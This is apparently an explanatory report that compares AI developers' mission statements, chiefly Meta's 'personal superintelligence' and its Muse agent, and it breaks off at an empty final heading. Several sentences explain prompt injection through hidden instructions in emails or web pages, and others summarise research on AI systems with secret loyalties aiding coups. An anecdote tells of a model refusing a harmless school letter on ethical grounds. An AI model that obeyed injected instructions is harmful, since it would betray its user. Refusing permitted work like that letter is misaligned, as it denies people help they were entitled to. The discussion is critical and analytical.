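# Personal superintelligence, truth-seeking and open AI: whom newer AI developers say they serve

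## The new mission statements and how to compare them

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence publish short mission statements to tell the public, investors and job applicants what the technology is for and who should gain from it. For years the best-known was that of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In its Charter of 2018, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity" and declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, meaning a duty like a trustee's to put someone else's interest first. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, used almost the same words before the US House of Representatives that April.

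Companies that have started up or changed course since then mostly promise something else. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, wants to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". Elon Musk's xAI wants to understand the universe. Mistral, a French developer, wants to put frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) in everyone's hands. Others describe the kind of machine they plan to build without saying who will benefit from it. These differences are easy to miss because nearly all of the companies use the same few words, especially "everyone" and "humanity".

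OpenAI's stated aims have moved closer to those of the newcomers. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) keeps the old sentence about all of humanity, but one of the three goals it now sets for the company is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". This may be the same promise in new words or a different promise, depending on distinctions that the mission statements rarely draw.

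### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AGI is a lesser milestone, which OpenAI's Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes AGI as the point where AI matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence as the point where it goes far beyond them. Chess engines beat every human player, and Thinking Machines observes in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* that AI models now solve long-standing mathematical problems on their own, but strength in one or two fields does not meet the "nearly all" requirement.

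Companies use the word more loosely than that, and the US government now uses it more loosely still. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". The new term means whatever US law already calls AI, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the statute, which covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have defined, probably including spam filters.

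The order also prompted the latest of several name changes at xAI. The company merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). For simplicity, this report still calls it xAI.

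Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals it should, but developers disagree about whose goals those are. Altman and Pachocki want systems "aligned with human intent", a phrase that doesn't specify which humans. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defines alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". Two companies can therefore both promise aligned AI but mean systems that would behave quite differently when one person's wishes conflict with other people's interests.

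A trained AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called its weights or parameters. A developer that offers "open weights" lets other people download these numbers, run the model on their own computers and change it. A company that keeps the weights private controls access to the model, so it can raise its prices, alter the model or cut a customer off. Once it has published the weights, it cannot take back the copies. Many companies call such models "open source", although in software that term traditionally requires more. Fortune (2025) noted that many people deny the label to Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, for that reason.

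The most useful distinction for comparing missions is between the beneficiary, the person or group the AI should be good for, and the director, the person or body that decides what the AI does. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg criticises unnamed rivals who, he says, want superintelligence "directed centrally" to automate all valuable work while humanity lives "on a dole of its output". His complaint is that humanity would be the beneficiary but would direct nothing. It is not clear that any large developer would endorse the future he describes, and Altman and Pachocki reject it for OpenAI: "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want."

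In an AI developer's mission statement, "everyone" can mean each person, served separately, or humanity as a whole. A navigation app that gives each driver the route that looks quickest for that driver may, on a busy evening, send hundreds of cars down the same side street, where they all sit in a queue. Another app might send some drivers the long way round so that traffic across the town moves faster. Both companies could advertise an app for everyone, but the first would mean each driver and the second would mean the combined result for all the people in town. Serving each person can also serve humanity as a whole, and several of the newer missions rest on the hope that it will.

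### The current wordings

Three of the developers in the table below are less familiar than Meta or xAI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, a division of Microsoft, and its wording comes from Suleyman (2025), *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*. Thinking Machines Lab is an American research and product company that builds AI for customers to adapt. Other phrases in the table come from Meta's August essay, SpaceXAI's *Careers* page, and the websites of Mistral and Safe Superintelligence.

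| Developer | Key phrase | Date of the wording | Whom the phrase names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "personal superintelligence for everyone" | 10 August 2026 | Everyone |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | "on a mission to understand the universe" | 2026 | Nobody |
| Mistral | "make frontier AI open to all" | On its site in November 2026 | All |
| Safe Superintelligence | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | On its site in August 2025 | Nobody |
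| Microsoft AI (Suleyman) | "firmly in service to humanity" | 6 November 2025 | Humanity |
| Thinking Machines | "build AI that extends human will and judgment" | July 2026 | Humans, without saying which |

Most of these wordings have been fairly stable. Safe Superintelligence has hardly changed its text. In the week of the launch, Hetzner (2024) quoted its description of safe superintelligence as "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap", and Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, still used the phrase about one goal and one product in August 2026. Musk's company has shortened its stated aim slightly. Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* that its mission at launch was to "understand the true nature of the universe".

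Thinking Machines has changed more. In an earlier description, the company looked forward to a future in which everyone could "make AI work for their unique needs and goals". The sentence it now calls its mission refers to human will and judgment and doesn't mention "everyone". Both versions include the idea of AI that people can adapt for themselves, so this looks like a change of emphasis. But the company now describes a property of its product rather than promising something to every person.

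Of the six, only Microsoft AI has a key phrase close to the older formula, and even its promise is a little different. OpenAI promised in 2018 that humanity would benefit, while Suleyman promises that the AI will serve humanity and that humans will stay in control of it, which is a claim about who directs the AI as much as about who benefits.

### Four questions for every mission

Readers can compare the mission statements by asking who benefits, who directs the AI, what good the company promises, and what holds the company to that promise.

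OpenAI's Charter names all of humanity as the beneficiary. In it, OpenAI promised to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all. This casts the company as a trustee that makes at least some of the decisions about AGI, while people at large receive the benefits. The Charter gives little detail about those benefits beyond safety and a pledge to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

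The Charter is fairly specific on the last question. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. Outsiders can debate whether that condition has been met, which they can't do with most mission statements. But the Charter names no outside judge of which rivals are value-aligned, and it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so OpenAI kept considerable discretion.

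The newer companies answer the same questions unevenly. On who benefits, Mistral offers frontier AI to "all" on its site and, a few lines down, "Mission-critical AI for enterprises and governments". The organisations it works with include the bank HSBC and the French Ministry of Defense. These aims can be compatible, since sales to banks and ministries can pay for models that anyone may use. But paying clients and the general public are different beneficiaries, so a reader has to ask which Mistral would favour if it had to choose. Promises to serve all have worried people before. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), an advisory panel that reported to OpenAI, found people enthusiastic about the company's mission but wary of a world where "all" too often ends up meaning "some".

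Meta says the individual user should direct the AI, within what Zuckerberg calls "important legal and safety boundaries". Thinking Machines divides that role among "individuals, organizations, humanity as a whole", who may well want different things. For example, an employee and an employer can disagree about what a system should do at work, and the company that owns the customised model will usually get its way. Suleyman's "humans in control" also leaves open which humans, since the phrase could refer to a government minister or the head of Microsoft.

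The developers promise different kinds of things. Zuckerberg promises help with whatever a person wants, from better health to a new business. Musk's company promises knowledge. Mistral promises access to AI and solutions to "the world's hardest problems". Thinking Machines wants people to keep using their own judgment where other developers might let the machine decide. Safe Superintelligence promises safety, which is a condition on the machine rather than a use for it, since a safe superintelligence might cure diseases, enrich its owners or sit idle.

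Some companies point to institutional checks that hold them to their missions, and others to commercial incentives. Zuckerberg says that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, though he acknowledges that Meta is "a founder-controlled company". Safe Superintelligence says its business model insulates its work from short-term commercial pressure. Thinking Machines argues that a developer of customisable AI earns more when its customers grow stronger in their own ways. Open weights are a stronger constraint than any of these, but they apply only to models already released and do not oblige a developer to release the next one.

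### What a mission statement is evidence of

A mission statement is good evidence of what a company wants to be judged by, but much weaker evidence of what it will do, partly because the company can rewrite it at any time. Zuckerberg, for example, wrote in 2024 that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", as Fortune recalled. A year later, in the letter that introduced personal superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By August 2026 he was promising to "resume releasing some open source models soon". Each statement presumably reflected Meta's thinking at the time, but a reader could not have used it to predict the next one.

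The intended audience also matters when comparing mission statements. On its careers page in 2026, xAI invites engineers to "build AI that advances humanity" and help understand the universe. A page by SpaceXAI about the company and its supercomputer in Memphis gives the mission as building tools that help researchers solve hard problems. SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job posting from June, combines the two in describing AI that can "accurately understand the universe and aid humanity in its pursuit of knowledge". These versions are compatible, but the immediate beneficiaries are researchers on the Memphis page and humanity in the posting. A critic and a defender of the company could each quote the version that suits them.

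A mission statement's omissions can be as informative as its wording. PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, found that Zuckerberg's 6,542-word August essay uses "balance of power" 23 times and never uses "advertising". Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter, and that money pays for the computing power the essay describes. The omission does not show that the promise is insincere, but readers need to look beyond the essay to understand Meta's incentives, because an assistant that knows a person's goals intimately would also be very valuable to advertisers.

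A mission statement is more useful when it makes a claim that could turn out false. Zuckerberg's essay makes several such commitments, including a private mode in which "even Meta cannot see" a user's information, and people will be able to check whether Meta delivers it. "Understand the universe" has no date or measure of progress, and it is hard to say what would count as failure. On its Memphis page, the company says it designed its chatbot, Grok, to "maximize truth and objectivity", which is easier to test because anyone can ask Grok questions and check the answers.

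## What Meta means by personal superintelligence

Meta uses "personal superintelligence" to mean an assistant with abilities beyond any human's that knows one person well and works towards that person's goals. Mark Zuckerberg announced the idea in a short letter on 30 July 2025. In an essay of 10 August 2026, he expanded it into a political philosophy covering jobs, privacy and government. A month later Meta launched an assistant called Muse, so some of the promises can now be compared with a product.

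Muse is not a superintelligence in the strict sense, and Meta calls it only "a first step", but it shows which parts of the idea Meta chose to build first. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that critics derided the August essay as fantastical.

### The agent and what it knows

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg promises everyone an AI agent that will work around the clock on their relationships, health, career, finances, home and hobbies. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly answers questions, an agent carries out tasks. Zuckerberg writes that his own agent monitors his sleep, gives him feedback while he trains, and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter at weekends.

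Muse, which went on sale in the United States on 8 September 2026, does a more modest version of this. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp and ask it to book travel, fill in forms or negotiate a lower bill, and it keeps working after they close the app. It can also turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list and remember which friends have dietary restrictions when it sends dinner invitations.

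In Meta's 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that the most useful assistant would be one that "knows us deeply". Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced the first model in the Muse family that April, describes an AI that "truly understands your world because it is built on it". Muse learns from its conversations and from the accounts that a user connects to it. Meta has a head start because it already runs the apps that much of the world uses to keep up with friends. Knowing a user well makes an assistant more helpful but also harder to leave. Someone who moves to a rival's agent after two years will have to explain their allergies, mortgage and family circumstances again, unless Meta lets people take the agent's memory with them.

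Glasses were central to the 2025 letter, in which Zuckerberg expected glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears to become people's "primary computing devices". In the August essay they are one device among several, and Muse started on phones and the web, with glasses "coming soon". Glasses raise a consent problem that phones raise less often, because the agent may store information about a friend across the table who hasn't agreed to it.

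### Privacy, for now, rests on policy

Zuckerberg promises a private mode, which he compares to the encryption on WhatsApp, but it was not ready when Muse launched. Muse runs on what Meta calls a Secure VM, a virtual machine that works like a separate computer in the cloud and holds both the agent and the user's data. A second program, the Sentinel, checks everything that Muse tries to send to the internet and asks the user for permission when necessary.

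These defences mainly protect the user from outsiders and from Muse's own mistakes. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Muse still sends limited data out of the virtual machine to run the AI model and to report on how the system is working. Meta's policies forbid it to look inside users' machines, but SiliconANGLE reported that David Singleton, a vice president at Meta's superintelligence lab, told *Wired* that it technically could. People can opt out of having Meta train its models on their interactions, which implies that Meta may train on those interactions by default.

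Meta's planned remedy is a Confidential VM, which encrypts the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. Meta promised it for "later this year" (2026). There was no clear report of a launch by early December, although a limited release could have gone unnoticed. Until it launches, users rely on a policy that Meta could change rather than a technical barrier that outside experts could examine.

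### Free for billions, and better for subscribers

Meta's claim to serve "everyone", as its slogan puts it, depends on free access. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction of extra computing power for those who want to pay. Muse is free for what Meta describes as most needs, with subscriptions available beyond that.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). That is quick growth for a product six weeks old and available in two countries, but it is only about one account for every 360 people who use Meta's apps on a given day, and account holders are not necessarily regular users. Meta said on its October 2025 earnings call that its older assistant, Meta AI, had more than a billion monthly users (VectorShift transcript).

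Meta's best models have reached paying customers first. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, introduced two models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Developers could use Muse Wonder at once through an API, a paid connection that lets their own software call the model. Wonder Full went to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, and Muse subscribers were due to get access next. For everyone else, Meta says it will use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models. One of the main additions is "Active Memory", which carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next and retrieves them when relevant.

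The new models brought Meta close to the leading developers. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from many benchmarks. In mid-October that was level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two below Claude Opus 5.5. Meta had started rebuilding its AI work from scratch only fourteen months earlier. The index measures general ability, so a high score doesn't show that a model serves its users well.

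### Invention and automation

Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence will contribute most through "invention, not automation". He argues that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but there is no limit to the useful things a superintelligence could invent for them, such as a drug for a relative's disease or a better way to run a small business. He mentions Meta researchers who are using AI to find crystal structures for augmented-reality glasses.

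He bases his whole argument about jobs on this distinction. He thinks employment depends on whether AI expands what individuals can do as fast as automation takes over their tasks. If it does, people take on new work before they lose the old. He expects more and smaller companies, and he imagines new occupations, such as running a one-person studio that designs custom toys or furniture. He also cites "recent statistics" suggesting that people's abilities might keep up, but does not say which statistics he means.

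He argues that computing power will always be finite, so using it for one thing means giving up another. If a data centre could either do the bookkeeping for a thousand small firms or search for a drug worth ten times as much, its owner would choose the drug search, so the bookkeepers would keep their jobs.

The argument is sound only if computing power stays scarce. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg considers an AI that could get "100x or more intelligence" from the same amount of electricity by improving its own efficiency. With a gain like that, the owner could use AI to search for the drug and do the bookkeeping too. Even if computing power stays scarce, the argument gives people more reason to expect to keep their jobs than their wages, because few firms will pay a bookkeeper much more than the AI would cost.

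Meta's own business also favors automation at present. PPC Land points to Advantage+, Meta's system for running advertising campaigns, which chooses the audiences, placements and budgets that human media buyers used to choose. In the second quarter of 2026, it was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year. This shows that Meta automates work when automation pays, though it does not refute a prediction about future superintelligence. Muse, too, has so far mostly automated errands. That may be exactly what people want from it, and it could free time for the inventing that Zuckerberg has in mind.

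### Alignment with one person

Zuckerberg argues that because people hold opposing values, a single superintelligence could not align with everyone and would have to favour some people's values over others'. He concludes that alignment should be defined separately for each person, with each agent sharing its user's goals and values.

He says most labs use alignment to enforce "a centralized set of values". His example is an unnamed leading model that refused to help someone write to a school's prospective parents because it objected to standardized testing on ethical grounds. If the story is accurate, most people would probably find the refusal silly, regardless of their views on standardized testing.

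People's values clearly conflict, but choosing whose goals an AI should pursue is only half of the alignment problem. The other half is getting it to pursue any chosen goals reliably. An agent that misunderstands its user is not aligned with anyone. Muse is also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page. An agent that obeys them serves the attacker's goals while the user believes it is still serving theirs. Sheasha writes that the engineers designed Muse assuming that it may be under attack, and that Meta will pay up to $130,000 to anyone who demonstrates a successful injection affecting one user. He also says that Muse will still make mistakes.

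For the longer term, Zuckerberg argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise agents for such tasks, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

This does not follow, because people can trust a product that does not deserve it, or use one heavily and wish they used it less. An average of 3.64 billion people a day used Meta's apps in the third quarter of 2026. Veiga notes that in August Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. The settlement does not prove the states' claims, but the apps' popularity clearly did not resolve whether they were good for their users.

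Adoption also becomes weaker evidence as agents improve. Anyone can tell when an assistant has booked the wrong flight, but it is much harder to tell whether a superintelligent financial adviser has picked the best pension or the second-best one. People would most want help with decisions like choosing a pension.

### Users who test the definition

Some users have goals that harm other people. Zuckerberg accepts that there must be legal and safety limits, and Muse has some. Sheasha describes separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to control the most serious risks. So Meta also imposes some values centrally, and it disagrees with other developers about how many to impose.

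Lawful requests are harder to handle than unlawful ones. A landlord might ask Muse to write a message discouraging a former tenant from pursuing a deposit he owes her. Helping would serve the user but harm the tenant, and refusing would be rather like the other model's refusal to write the school letter. Neither the letter nor the essay contains a rule for such cases. Zuckerberg argues more broadly that people with capable agents will keep one another in check, but that would help the tenant only if she had a good agent too.

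The private mode also conflicts with Zuckerberg's wish for AI companies to work with law enforcement to identify people who misuse their systems. Automatic filters could perhaps still run inside a machine that Meta cannot open, but Meta's staff could not read the conversations to find out what anyone was planning. Encrypted messaging services have faced the same conflict for years, and Meta has generally accepted it on WhatsApp to protect privacy.

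A single user's goals can also conflict. Someone training for a marathon may tell Muse to cancel the evening's run and order a pizza. In the 2025 letter, Zuckerberg hoped that personal superintelligence would help people become the person they "aspire to be", which suggests that the agent should at least make a case for the run. But he also insists that people should decide for themselves what matters in their lives, and this user has chosen the pizza. A good human coach would probably order it and ask about the next run.

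Muse is supposed to turn long-term goals into plans and make suggestions without being asked, so it will often have to choose between nagging and giving in. Meta says that each person stays in control of their Muse, and Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as purchases. These rules give the user the final say but don't specify how hard Muse should argue first, and an agent that knows a person deeply could argue very persuasively.

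The definition fits children worst. Zuckerberg promises everyone a tutor with a PhD in every subject, and he describes his eight-year-old daughter writing code and producing videos with AI. But Ortutay reported that Muse is only for people aged 18 and over, so for now "everyone" means every adult. If Meta admits children, it will have to decide whose goals count. A ten-year-old may want to play games until midnight while her parents want her asleep by nine. Most people would let the parents decide much of this for the child's own good, gradually giving her more say as she grows up.

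That means the child benefits while the parents decide how, an arrangement Zuckerberg rejects when an AI company would be deciding for adults. Meta can consistently treat children differently, but then "helping each person achieve their goals" cannot be the whole of alignment, and Meta will have to specify what else it includes. The private mode would also need a rule for children, since it might close a child's conversations to her parents as well as to Meta.

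### How fair is the charge against other developers?

In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg defined personal superintelligence partly by contrasting it with the aims of unnamed rivals, who he said would automate all valuable work and leave humanity on a dole.

The charge has some basis in OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by the work it can do better than people and makes the company a kind of trustee for humanity. A reader of both passages could reasonably worry that a few companies will run the AI systems while everyone else waits for a share of the benefits.

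But the definition in OpenAI's Charter describes what a machine can do, without committing the company to using it for everything, and the Charter also contains a pledge against concentrating power unduly. OpenAI has since moved further from what Zuckerberg described. Altman and Pachocki reject full automation, and their aim of a personal AGI for everyone is very close to Meta's slogan. Suleyman, at Microsoft, makes human control a condition of the whole project.

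The products do not support the charge well either. OpenAI's ChatGPT was already a very popular consumer assistant when Zuckerberg wrote the letter, and Google and Anthropic also offered assistants to the public. With all of these assistants, as with Muse, the user decides what to ask for and the company sets the limits. These companies do sell AI to businesses that hope to automate work, but so does Meta, which advertises Muse Wonder for "personal and professional" tasks and offered it to developers before it reached ordinary Muse users.

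In the August essay, Zuckerberg made the milder claim that most other labs focus on building AI for "companies, governments, or other institutions". This describes more fairly where some of them put their effort, but the difference is still one of degree, and rivals can narrow it at any time by improving their consumer products. The claim about a dole was mostly a caricature, although it raises the real question of who will direct very powerful AI, which Meta also has to answer.

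### Open weights

Meta's policy on open weights has changed direction several times. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 with open weights and presented it as a match for the best closed models. Zuckerberg argued then that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). But even at that time he said on a podcast that a big enough change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to release, so the caution in the 2025 letter was less of a reversal than it looked.

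The practical break came in April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark but kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from the Llama family, although Zuckerberg said that open models would follow. He repeated the promise in his 10 August essay, writing that Meta would release "some" open source models "soon".

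Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a model with 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell it with few conditions. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Two months later, Meta released two much stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed.

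Meta has therefore kept its promise as Zuckerberg worded it. In practice, though, it opens a small model and sells access to the large ones. This does less for the goal he set out in 2024, because a company that wants the most capable Muse model must still get it from Meta on Meta's terms.

Safety and money may each explain part of the change. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not depend on selling access to its models. By October 2026, Meta was charging developers $4 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to Muse Wonder, so giving away that model's weights would reduce Meta's sales.

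Glimmer makes one part of personal superintelligence available early by giving users a degree of control that Muse did not offer at its launch. Someone who runs Glimmer on their own computer can keep Meta from seeing their conversations, and Meta cannot alter or withdraw that copy. Hugging Face recommends it for personal assistants where privacy matters. Users have to set it up themselves and accept a weaker model, so it is unlikely to reach billions of people.

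### The board and the advertisers

Zuckerberg writes that nobody, himself included, should be the "sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed". He says Meta "is implementing" the independent directors' new power over safety criteria for releases, which suggests the work was unfinished in August. It is unclear whether the directors have since approved any criteria or reviewed Muse Wonder before its release in October. PPC Land points out that Meta could settle such questions by publishing the criteria and disclosing the reviews.

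The arrangement would be a real check if the directors used it, and Zuckerberg deserves some credit for proposing to limit his own authority. But in a founder-controlled company the founder has enough votes to choose the directors, so a board that blocked an important model might soon be replaced. The essay also doesn't state what happens to a model that fails the board's pre-release review.

The power also does not cover all of the danger Zuckerberg describes. He writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Criteria for releasing models would not obviously apply to a model that Meta never released. The safety criteria also might not cover the central promise of personal superintelligence, that the agent works for its user's goals and not the company's.

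That promise matters most where keeping it could cost Meta money. In the third quarter of 2025, advertising brought in $50.08 billion of the company's $51.24 billion in revenue, or almost 98%, according to PPC Land. When Meta (2026) reported its second-quarter results, total revenue had grown to $64.6 billion, and the company still listed "our reliance on advertising revenue" among its business risks. It expects to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-term investments. Subscriptions to an assistant that is a few months old are unlikely to cover much of that, so advertising is funding Meta's work on personal superintelligence for now.

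Meta's one specific commitment here is that Muse does not share people's conversations, or the data in their virtual machines, with Meta's advertising systems. If Meta keeps this commitment, it removes the most obvious worry about an assistant that knows its user's debts and illnesses. But the commitment covers only what passes from Muse to the advertising business, which could still influence what Muse suggests. When a user asks Muse to find running shoes, an advertiser would gladly pay to be the first suggestion. PPC Land asks whose goals would prevail when a consumer's agent deals with an advertising system that works for Meta and its clients, and notes that Zuckerberg does not answer this in his essay.

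A user could ask Muse to help her spend half as much time on Instagram. By Zuckerberg's definition, an aligned agent would do its best for her, perhaps by summarising her friends' news once a day so that she never has to open the app. Meta would lose some advertising revenue each time this worked, and if millions of people asked for the same help, the company would have a strong financial reason to make Muse slightly worse at providing it.

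## Would giving everyone a superintelligence keep people safe?

Zuckerberg presents personal superintelligence as a safety measure as well as a product. In Meta's August essay, he argues that people will be safest when almost everyone has a superintelligent agent, because they will then keep one another in check, which he calls a balance of power. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

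His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's values conflict.
2. So no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone.
3. If a few people, companies or governments held most of the world's superintelligence, or if an AI held it, everyone else would be worse off.
4. If many people have superintelligent agents, they will check one another, and they will check businesses and governments too.
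5. If billions of people trust these agents with important tasks, developers must have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals.
6. So the way to make superintelligence safe is to distribute it widely.

Few people would dispute that values conflict or that concentrated power is dangerous. Most of the disagreement is about whether people with powerful agents would keep one another in check, and whether their agents would be even roughly equal in power.

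### One superintelligence for all

Zuckerberg is clearly right that "humanity is not a monoculture." A cattle farmer and an animal-rights campaigner want different laws, so an AI that governed both would disappoint at least one.

But an AI could be acceptable to everyone without sharing everyone's values. The farmer and the campaigner both want clean drinking water, and they already live under the same courts. A superintelligence that did nothing except prevent engineered pandemics would not take a side in their quarrel about cattle. Zuckerberg could reply that whoever writes the list of things this AI may do could later add to it. That is a serious worry, but Meta's own legal and safety limits also amount to a central list, so the dispute is over how long such a list should be and who should write it.

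Meta's concern about concentrated power has good support outside the company. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could remove an old protection against dictators. Anyone who tries to seize a country needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and fails if enough of them refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their work would need far fewer people to cooperate. Davidson and his colleagues worry especially about AI systems with secret loyalties and about a few people having exclusive access to the strongest systems.

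One of their remedies is to share powerful capabilities among several independent parties, rather than with everyone. Zuckerberg mostly compares a world where one actor has a superintelligence with one where everybody does, and skips the arrangements in between. Some of these already exist. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, notes in his Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon* that OpenAI and Anthropic both offered models with strong hacking abilities to selected defenders first.

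Zuckerberg doesn't want power balanced everywhere. He writes that the people who keep criminals in check must always have "a greater balance of power and resources", meaning more computing power and sometimes better models. He also wants the United States to stay ahead of China and supports export controls that slow foreign laboratories down. A Chinese official could use Zuckerberg's own reasoning to object that nobody can check a country with a large lead. Zuckerberg's answer is that the leading nations will determine how far democratic values spread. Many readers will agree, but this answer relies on the right people holding more power, a defence he doesn't accept from AI companies.

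### Two lawyers in a courtroom

Zuckerberg supports his claim about checks and balances with three thought experiments. In one, a single person has a superintelligent lawyer and can win in court even when the facts are against them. He argues that if everyone has such a lawyer, courts will be fairer than they are today.

This is the most convincing of the three. A tenant trying to recover a deposit often has no lawyer, while her landlord may have a good one. If both had an excellent lawyer, the outcome would depend more on who was right. A human judge might struggle to follow the arguments of two superintelligent lawyers, and cheap lawyers could flood the courts with lawsuits, but people could probably deal with these problems as they appeared.

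The example works because both sides in a lawsuit are known, they meet in one place, a judge enforces the rules, and the loser can often appeal. The tenant's lawyer has to answer only the landlord's lawyer, so equal skill more or less cancels out.

Computer security is different. A hospital has to protect every computer, password and employee against anyone in the world, and an attacker can target the weakest one. Giving the hospital and each attacker the same AI doesn't make the contest even, because the hospital can stop thousands of attempts and still lose its records to the next one.

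Zuckerberg's best answer is that defenders might eventually run out of security flaws to fix. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe explain how this could happen in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). At first, extra effort on both sides helps attackers, who find flaws that nobody has fixed. With enough effort, defenders can find nearly all the flaws themselves, leaving attackers little to discover. Zuckerberg similarly expects AI to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", meaning there is a mathematical proof that it lacks certain kinds of flaw.

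If that happens, wide access to AI could well make software safer in the long run. The transition is harder, because a good model may find a flaw in seconds while a small hospital may need months to replace the machine that contains it. Even perfect code won't stop an employee from telling a caller their password. Zuckerberg seems to accept part of this, since he wants developers to give the government partly trained versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. Giving defenders of critical systems this head start is sensible, but it differs from the thought experiment, in which everyone has equal access.

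His third example is business, where he argues that a single company with superintelligence would beat all its competitors, but that the economy would become more dynamic if everyone had it. Customers would probably gain from that. A baker with a brilliant agent could do her own accounts, design a better oven and sell to people she couldn't reach before.

But the supermarket down the road would have brilliant agents too, along with more money, more customers and a thousand shops. Once every business has equally good software, these other advantages matter more. The baker might do much better than she does now and still lose ground to the supermarket. Her position relative to the supermarket is what matters for Zuckerberg's safety argument, because her ability to check a bigger business depends on it.

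### One attacker in 100,000

Wide access is risky when defenders have to stop every attack. Suppose one user in every 100,000 wants to cause serious harm, so a million users include 10 attackers. If each attacker tries once and defenders stop each attempt 95% of the time, the chance that all 10 fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

The odds get worse quickly as more people gain access, unless defences also improve:

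| Users | Attackers | Chance that every attack fails if defenders stop 95% | Share that defenders must stop for a 60% chance that every attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | Practically zero | 99.995% |

Muse already has more than 10 million accounts, but nothing suggests that 100 of its users are planning catastrophes. The numbers in this example are invented, and the true share of attackers could be much higher or lower. But if that share stays constant as users grow from a million to a billion, defenders have to cut their failures from one attempt in 20 to one in 20,000 just to keep the overall risk from rising.

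The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which real attacks often aren't. If all 10 attackers used the same method, defenders would stop either all of them or none, depending on whether they had prepared for that method. There would be a 95% chance of no harm and a 5% chance that all 10 attacks would succeed.

Zuckerberg replies that defenders will also have AI, with more computing power behind it. This could raise the 95% a great deal. He also argues that restricting what people can do with AI leads towards centralization, and that ordinary users need these capabilities to protect the many small systems that no expert looks after. Both points have some force for software. But neither shows that defence would improve as fast as the number of attackers grew, and whether it did could depend greatly on the kind of attack.

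### When one success is too many

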